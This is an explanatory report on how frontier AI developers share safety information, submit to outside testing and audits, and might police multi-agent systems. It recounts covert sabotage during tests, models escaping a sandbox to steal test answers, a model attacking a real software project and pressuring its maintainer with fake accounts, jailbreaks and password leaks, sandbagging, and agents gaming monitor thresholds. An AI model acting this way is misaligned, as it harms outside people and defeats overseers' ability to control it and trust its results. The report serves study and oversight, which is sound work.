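A model may recognise an open test. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Its rate of covert sabotage was about the same in those runs as in the others, but if a model behaved well only when it detected signs of a test, the results would be useless. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some tests private, even if they are willing to share the software that runs them.

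### The Frontier Model Forum

Some safety information is too dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) is as useful to attackers as to other developers. The leading American companies exchange such material through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined.

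The Forum began with informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped to notify the relevant researchers at the other companies. In March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, every member signed the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. Members may share three kinds of information:

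- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and who might be behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

The information goes only to other members, who may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company that discovers a jailbreak could send it to its rivals, whose security teams could try it on their own models and train them to resist it, but the rivals could not use it to make their models better at selling things.

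*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives numbers or describes a particular fix, so outsiders have to take these claims largely on trust. They also can't read the full agreement, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that this left no way to find out how the Forum would enforce it.

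The same commenter nevertheless saw an advantage in private channels, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send other developers worrying results that they would never approve for publication.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem most willing to share information when an outsider threatens them all. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese "distillation" attacks. Distillation means training one model on a better model's answers. Meserole told Congress that this copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards, which makes it a safety problem (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply, so the companies had a commercial reason to cooperate even without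 the safety concern.

The Forum had six members when Meserole, its executive director, testified in June, and none was SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which would help the developers that now have to discover each jailbreak themselves. But existing members may become more guarded as more competitors join.

### Project Glasswing

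In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted security researchers models with fewer restrictions.

The idea is to give defenders a head start. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps the hospital if the hospital can fix it before an attacker has a comparable model. On 9 June, about nine weeks after presenting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The public model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the selected defenders kept part of their advantage.

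The length of the head start also depends on how far Mythos was ahead of other models. Meserole told Congress that its hacking abilities were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Restricting the model gave defenders a useful amount of time if Epoch AI is right, but attackers could soon expect something similar from another developer if Meserole is.

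With Glasswing, Anthropic gave up some early sales but kept control of the model and chose who could use it. Restricting access is a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it can exclude organisations that badly need help. Meserole said small water, energy, healthcare and local government operators are especially exposed to AI-assisted attacks. They are also the least likely to have staff who could use early access.

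### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies published their results in August.

All of these models were already on the market, and neither company gave the other its weights. OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through Anthropic's public API, the interface that customers' software uses to access a model. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, such as filters that block a dangerous request before the model can answer. The models kept their safety training because the testers wanted to examine it.

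In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had a secret password and the tester tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for an acrostic poem that spelled out the password. Opus 4 recognised the trick and offered a poem about mushrooms instead. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on that set of tests. But in a separate example, Opus 4 correctly explained that it was facing an attack and then gave away the password.

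Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to draw out false claims, it refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was concerned that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It also found some sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, in every model except o3.

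These comparisons are rough. In some tests, OpenAI gave Claude prompts it had chosen because they fooled OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have had different weaknesses. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had made mistakes that counted against Claude in one test.

OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found in its models generally matched what it was already working on. The range of Anthropic's tests was probably more useful, since they included whistleblowing and other situations that OpenAI had not made a priority. OpenAI also found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that common software would make the next round easier.

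Shortly after the research, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of violating Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the events were unrelated (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped to make such collaboration more regular.

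The companies came close to a second round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, and the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

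Ehsan suspects that voluntary cross-testing is unstable. A rival's testers learn where a model is weak, and they can collect its answers for distillation. Their written warning also becomes evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". A company that doesn't take part has no such warning on file, so Ehsan thinks only a rule that applies to every company would last.

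The 2025 exercise counts against the strong version of this argument, since both companies volunteered and published the criticism. But they tested models already on sale, and OpenAI had released a newer one by the time the results came out. A warning about a model due for release next week would be far more useful but also far more awkward to have on file, and even the binding deal excluded unreleased models.

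### What developers keep back

Developers rarely share the details of how they train their models, mainly to protect trade secrets that could save a rival months of expensive experiments. They also withhold some of their models' reasoning, partly for the same reason. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and kept the full text private, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. The full text is useful for distillation because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Unfortunately, safety researchers also look there for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In the sabotage test, for instance, Gemini's reasoning said it needed "to intervene subtly".

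Security is a stronger reason for withholding unreleased models, jailbreaks that still work and details of defences. It is a weaker reason for withholding them from a trusted tester than from the public, so it doesn't fully explain why the companies left unreleased models out of the 2026 deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would also keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which isn't a competitor.

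Companies will also share less if they fear regulatory penalties or lawsuits, the Forum warns. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on competition law and on whether the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Legal caution can affect even plans for preventing accidents. According to ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that a company can face accusations of deceptive marketing if it publishes a very specific promise and fails to keep it. This gives companies an incentive to be vague about details that outsiders need.

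Embarrassment is harder to prove, because nobody gives it as a reason for not sharing. It matters most for near misses, since no victim is likely to report them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Hugging Face announced it had detected an attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for a hacking test and confined them to a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. They broke out to steal the answers to the test. If OpenAI had stopped them before they got out, it would have learned almost as much about its models, but other developers might never have heard about the attempt.

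The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports to government. It argues that a very broad duty to report would bury serious cases under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a purely voluntary system would let a company leave out its worst near miss.

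### Safety research that improves the product

Some safety research makes AI more capable, which gives developers another reason to keep it private. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for teaching AI systems goals that are hard to specify, by training them on human judgements of their behaviour. The method later became a standard way to turn raw language models into useful chatbots, and so helped start the commercial race that now worries many safety researchers.

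In the 2025 cross-tests, reasoning models generally behaved best, and OpenAI concluded that reasoning, too, helps with both capability and safety. There were exceptions, such as Opus 4, which did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning switched on.

A company does better by keeping a safety method to itself if sharing it would lose the company more business to a rival than the company would gain from that rival being safer. Even a developer that cares only about safety may hesitate to publish the method, because doing so could speed up every developer.

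Yet rivals would adopt these methods most willingly, because a company doesn't need persuading to use a training method that makes its model both safer and more useful, as it would to install a filter that annoys its customers. Keeping such a training method secret can therefore leave other companies' models more dangerous than necessary. Whether a developer should share a method depends on how much it adds to safety compared with speed, but the developer's own estimate is hard to trust when the developer profits from secrecy.

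The risk that sharing safety work will make a rival's models more capable is much smaller for most of what the Forum handles. Telling a rival that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, for example, does little to improve its next model's capabilities. Developers therefore can't reasonably use this risk as a general excuse for keeping such information private.

### Getting developers to share more

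Credit is already a strong incentive for publishing research and tools. Researchers like to put their names to their work, and Amodei's evidence about recruits suggests that good practices help a company hire. Letting researchers publish is also a far cheaper way to attract them than the $100 million pay packages that Zeff mentions for top researchers.

Credit is a weaker incentive for sharing accident reports, but it can help if outsiders reward candour. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes. OpenAI had the most notorious escape but came first, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last. This is a reasonable result if the aim is to encourage companies to disclose what happened.

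For near misses, protection from punishment would probably work better. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could similarly protect reports without excusing the conduct they describe. It would need an independent recipient like NASA, because few companies would admit near misses freely to a body made up of their competitors.

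The Forum wants companies to be able to share information without automatically triggering a legal duty to report it. That would remove one reason not to share, but an overly broad rule could let a company hide a serious accident by mentioning it to its rivals first. A safer rule would keep existing duties to report serious incidents and protect only the additional information a company volunteers.

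Shared funding is useful because every developer benefits from safety research no matter who pays for it, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Meserole said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Even if the six members had paid for all of it in equal shares, each would have paid only about $600,000 a year. One of the pay packages that Zeff mentions is ten times the whole sum. Ehsan notes that Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter, which is about 320 times what the Forum allocated.

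In December 2023 OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Companies could easily afford more. A fixed contribution from each member would stop them from waiting for one another to contribute, and a panel independent of the members could fund projects likely to embarrass them. More money would not be enough, since outside researchers often lack the compute to study large models, and a grant doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

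## Outside testing and auditing

In February 2026 METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, began a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR documented the process, including the compromises.

### One assessment from start to finish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that developers use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

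The companies took part voluntarily, and no regulator appointed METR. METR is a non-profit that relies on donors, though it discloses on its website that companies also give it access to their models and credit for running them.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning, which customers usually can't see. Each also answered questions about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR combined this information with its own tests and public evidence.

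METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response. The companies had no right to approve the final text, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The public report came out in May, about two months after the assessment window closed.

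METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It expected the situation to get substantially worse within months. The breach of Hugging Face that summer was at least consistent with these findings, since OpenAI's agents escaped and people caught them, though those agents were running without guardrails.

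METR could not delay a model or require a repair, and no company had promised to respond to the verdict. A company that disliked how the process was going could also have left without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving any of its information for release. All four companies stayed to the end, but readers know that only because METR named them.

METR is open about how this affected its work. It depends on good relationships with the companies, so it offered them the silent exit, rarely challenged their redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to believe. Still, one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs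 the evaluation.

### What an assessor gets to see

"External testing" can mean anything from a week with a public chatbot to a desk in the company's office.

| Access | What an assessor can learn |
|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on |
| Early version of a model | The same, in time to affect the release |
| Model with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past them |
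| Raw reasoning | Whether the model is hiding an ability or planning to deceive |
| Internal documents and answers from staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions |
| Work inside the company | Whether staff do what the documents describe |

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that it intends to release, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes deeper access for some questions. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model and some of the company's own test results. Groups testing for hacking and biological dangers tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several others read its raw reasoning, which let them look for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

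Removing safeguards is important because it lets testers see what a model is able to do. If a tester asks a model with safeguards for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal worked once, but not whether the model could have helped. If it could, the refusal is the public's only protection, and someone will eventually find a jailbreak.

METR worked mainly from documents when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material let METR judge Anthropic's argument that the danger from its models automating research was low. But a reviewer who works from documents usually has to trust that they accurately describe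 what happens inside the company.

The results also depend on how an assessor runs the tests. A model that fails a hacking exercise in one attempt may pass if it gets ten attempts and a tool for running code. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessors should now disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. Without those details, readers can't rule out that a reassuring result may only reflect weak testing.

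OpenAI also keeps some control over what assessors publish. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. OpenAI says this is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract extracts it has released don't limit it to those reasons for refusing. Its definition of confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, so an assessor who finds something alarming before launch needs OpenAI's written permission to tell the public. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the terms, and METR's pilot shows that OpenAI can also accept looser ones.

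### Tests, audits and people on the inside

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that an outside assessor can serve.

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the whole argument from the results to the decision. A test of bioweapon skills, for instance, may turn out to measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology.
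- **Robustness** means examining the same safety claim by different methods. Assessors bring their own tests, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra hands. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's staff then use.

Robustness work is the most likely to catch problems the developer never thought of. Confirmation costs less and can catch mistakes in what the developer has considered. Supplementation often improves a company's testing, but it is a poor check on the company because the specialist works for the people whose judgement is in question. So a company that announces it worked with 20 outside experts may have had no independent check.

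These functions mostly concern tests and the reasoning built on them. An audit is broader, comparing a company's conduct with a standard or with the company's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for audits that cover the whole organisation, carry a stated level of assurance and continue over time. For example, someone testing OpenAI's finished model would probably never have learned about the unmonitored training runs that preceded the Hugging Face breach, but an auditor could have found the gap quickly by comparing a list of training runs with the monitoring records.

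An embedded evaluator, of the kind Amodei promised in September, works inside the company and can ask follow-up questions and notice things that no one put in a report. But the evaluator may start to see issues the way the company's staff do. American bank regulators, who keep examiners at the largest banks, rotate them partly to prevent this.

METR (2026) thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. That makes sense if staff have already used the model for months by then. But a launch deadline forces a company to act on a date that outsiders can see, so periodic reviews need some other deadline to replace it.

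### What outsiders have found

In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. METR reported in March that the employee had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's security staff, who had built these systems and presumably tried to break them, had missed these weaknesses.

METR published findings from the collaboration in the four-company report, some of them for the first time, and said it would like to do the same elsewhere. Anthropic got a list of weaknesses in its defences, and other developers got a warning to look for similar ones in theirs. This is about as well as outside testing can go, but the collaboration happened because an Anthropic employee proposed it.

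OpenAI had a similar experience with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them, so its staff retrained them to be as harmful as possible. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat such a large experiment, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Any company could keep such a record with little effort, and doing so leaves the decision with the developer while making criticism awkward to ignore.

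Anthropic has also gone beyond a single trial of external review. By May 2026, METR had reviewed two of its sabotage reports and the automated research section of its Risk Report. For that section, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. The updated review accounts for revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

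Government institutes do some of this testing too. OpenAI credits the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with "concrete improvements in our systems", including work on safeguards against biological misuse. These institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can draw on classified expertise. But they still usually need a company's consent to see an unreleased model, and a government may go easy on a company it regards as a national asset. The institutes' network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) reports that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. The network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European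 Union.

In July 2026, the British institute discovered by accident that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a hacking test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's hacking safeguards and left its internet access on. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that nobody came to harm. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. In its own later assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

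The test revealed something important about the model, but it also exposed a stranger to an attack. Companies cite the dangers of testing when they argue for tight control over assessors.

American developers may soon have to fit more government testing into their schedules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an executive order from June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. METR's assessment window was about that long, but METR then needed two more months to publish its report. Thirty days may be enough to find a problem, but it leaves little time to argue about it, let alone fix it.

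### The Joint Commitment

Until September 2026, each developer decided for itself whether to have an auditor. That month, six companies promised to have one, all on the same day and in the same words.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has four points. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

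1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
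4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which the White House listed in December as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

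Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. The companies being checked therefore wrote the rules themselves in about a week, which probably explains why the text is short and omits the difficult parts.

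The Joint Commitment has no penalties, sets no standard for the auditor to apply, and doesn't define "independent". The third point is mostly what the Forum calls confirmation, so a company could satisfy it by having someone review its monitoring without running any new tests on a model. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four points don't require anyone else to see the result.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, Duball reported. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was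 "very hard" to have somebody come and get into the models because they are so complex.

The original text had no dates either. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan give the details:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
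| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may not yet know what to audit against. The board committee may then meet to review compliance before the auditor has found anything. A company could meet every deadline and still have no outside judgement of its safety work by February.

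Even so, the timetable is useful because anyone can ask the companies on 1 January who their auditors are. A company without one will have to explain itself while five competitors name theirs. This is a mild version of the penalty for being the only company to refuse, and it works only if the others have appointed auditors.

### Paying for bad news

Developers willingly pay for outside testing as a form of quality control when the results stay private. It lets them fix weaknesses before criminals or their own models find them.

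It is harder to persuade companies to let assessors publish bad results. A company may want a public verdict because a good one would reassure customers, investors and politicians. But a good verdict reassures them only if the assessor sometimes gives bad ones. Every company would therefore like its own assessor to be lenient, even though it benefits from assessors in general being strict.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for its models, though some decline payment. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying directly for favorable results, but an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

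Credit rating agencies show how badly outside assessment can fail when the companies being assessed pay for it. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s most of their income has come from the borrowers they rate. Before the 2008 crash, banks needed top ratings to sell bundles of mortgages, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating they were offered. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its highest rating in 2006.

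Letting a company choose among auditors can keep serious flaws hidden even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three auditors independently has a 70% chance of finding it. If all three must publish, the chance that no report mentions the flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the company can instead consult the same three auditors in private and publish only the most favourable opinion, the flaw stays hidden if at least one of them misses it. The chance of that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 66%.

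Financial auditors have a similar conflict, because they are paid by the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of executives, responsible for hiring auditors.

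Companies still pay their own auditors, and frauds still happen, but financial auditing works tolerably well because of other safeguards. The law requires listed companies to be audited. Auditors judge the accounts against detailed public rules, and their opinion appears in the public annual report. A separate body inspects the auditors. The Joint Commitment copies the outside auditor and the independent directors but leaves out nearly all the safeguards that make them effective.

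AI assessors also depend on developers for access, and have less recourse than financial auditors if it is refused. METR's difficulty with the four companies came from needing their permission for this assessment and future ones, and had little to do with fees. A financial auditor whose client withholds records can refuse to sign, which puts the client in serious trouble with investors and the law. METR can't apply that pressure, because it has nothing to report if a developer withholds a model.

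### Remedies and security objections

The best evidence on fixing auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Under this system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later received bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

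Pooled fees would be easy to copy. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company being assessed would pay the assessor. No company would have to reveal secrets, and the fees would be tiny compared with the cost of training a model.

**Random assignment** is harder. Many people can measure smoke from a chimney, but the Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. A group that specialises in biological weapons can't judge a company's network security. With only three or four suitable assessors in each field, companies would still get to know them all, although they couldn't drop one for being too strict. The pool of assessors would have to grow first. An industry body might help by certifying auditors, as long as it didn't simply certify the ones its members liked.

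Neither remedy solves the problem of access, because an assessor with independent funding still can't examine a model that the company won't show. Companies would also have to agree in advance on a minimum level of access for every assessor, so that an assessor couldn't lose access next year for writing a critical report this year. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* goes further, concluding from METR's findings that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory.

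**Liability for assessors** would give them a reason to be thorough, since those who carelessly approved a dangerous model could be sued, but it could also deter them from doing assessments at all. In 2010 Congress made rating agencies liable, like other experts, for ratings quoted in the documents used to sell new securities. The agencies promptly refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Some asset-backed securities legally required a quoted rating, so their sales stopped until the regulator waived the requirement. A small non-profit that tests models has far less money than Moody's, so it would have even more reason to refuse. Limiting liability to dishonesty or gross carelessness would probably work better.

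Publication duties look like the most promising remedy to start with, because some would require little of developers. Medical journals faced a version of the silent exit when drug companies published only the trials that went well. In 2005 leading journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. Developers could likewise announce, before an assessment starts, who the assessor is, what it will examine, what access it will have and when it will finish. If a company then pulled out, people would notice. The company could still remove sensitive details from the final report, provided the assessor was free to say how much those details mattered.

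Developers' main objection to outside testing and auditing is security. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and expects them to prove that they can protect it before they receive any. It is particularly concerned about training data and model weights. This is reasonable, since a stolen copy of the weights would make the developer's own safeguards irrelevant. Security is also a reason not to assign assessors at random, because a company might have to admit people whose security it had never checked.

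The incidents of 2026 strengthened the objection. After problems in hacking tests that outside groups ran on its models, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. It said it would also review how testers isolate a model, when they must stop and whom they must tell. The review seems right, and the attack during the British institute's test is another reason for it. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. Dangerous tests need better containment no matter who runs them, so the danger is a weak reason to leave them all to the developer.

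Most of the security problem also comes from a few kinds of access. An assessor rarely needs a copy of the weights. It can run tests on the company's own computers, read documents in a secure room, and question staff without taking anything away. In a single month, METR had access to the most capable internal models of four rival companies, including the models' raw reasoning. A company that refuses its new auditor similar access will therefore find it hard to justify the refusal on security grounds alone.

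## Safety checks spread across many AI agents and operators

AI agents increasingly interact with agents that other companies built and other people instructed. An audit of one company's models can miss dangers that arise from these interactions. No single developer sees the whole exchange, so several parties would have to share the work of checking it.

Spreading safety checks across many AI agents and operators is the most literal kind of distributed safety, but it is still mostly a proposal. Developers have shared the technical standards that let agents communicate, but they have not shared the power to police what agents do.

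### How many agents could add up to one powerful system

Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single model that its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it could instead emerge as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another and together can do what no single agent can.

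Their main reason is cost. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Improving that software could suddenly make the whole network more capable without producing a new model to test, and people might not notice for some time.

The paper also relied on the weaknesses of individual models, and models have improved a great deal since December 2025. But the argument from cost still holds, and large groups of agents have already done remarkable work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that OpenAI used a large group of agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. However, those agents all worked for one company, which could monitor the whole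 group, so a patchwork AGI with many owners is still a hypothesis.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, starting with the design of the market where agents trade. Besides the gateways and human approvals described earlier, every agent would have an unforgeable ID linked to its legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record what it did. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

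Someone would have to operate this market, perhaps a cloud company or an industry body. Its basic weakness is leakage. Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the requests that need approval. If agents made 10,000 important requests a day and each took two minutes to check, the operator would need about 42 people working eight hours a day on checks alone.

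The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent would have to resist manipulation by other agents and have a reliable off switch that also stops any work it has passed on. Developers would build these features, and certifiers would test them periodically. But careful developers, who would bear a higher safety tax, could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more, but they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

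In the third layer, independent overseers would watch the whole market and have the authority to intervene. Their software would look for warning signs, such as a group of agents working more and more closely together while the group's abilities increase sharply. Agents might learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm, so the overseers would keep the triggers secret and change them.

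External regulation is the last layer. Governments would decide who is liable for harm and prevent any group of agents from accumulating too much computing power, while insurers could refuse to cover agents with poor controls. All this needs some central authority, which could be captured by powerful companies or, in the worst case, by the AI network it is meant to control.

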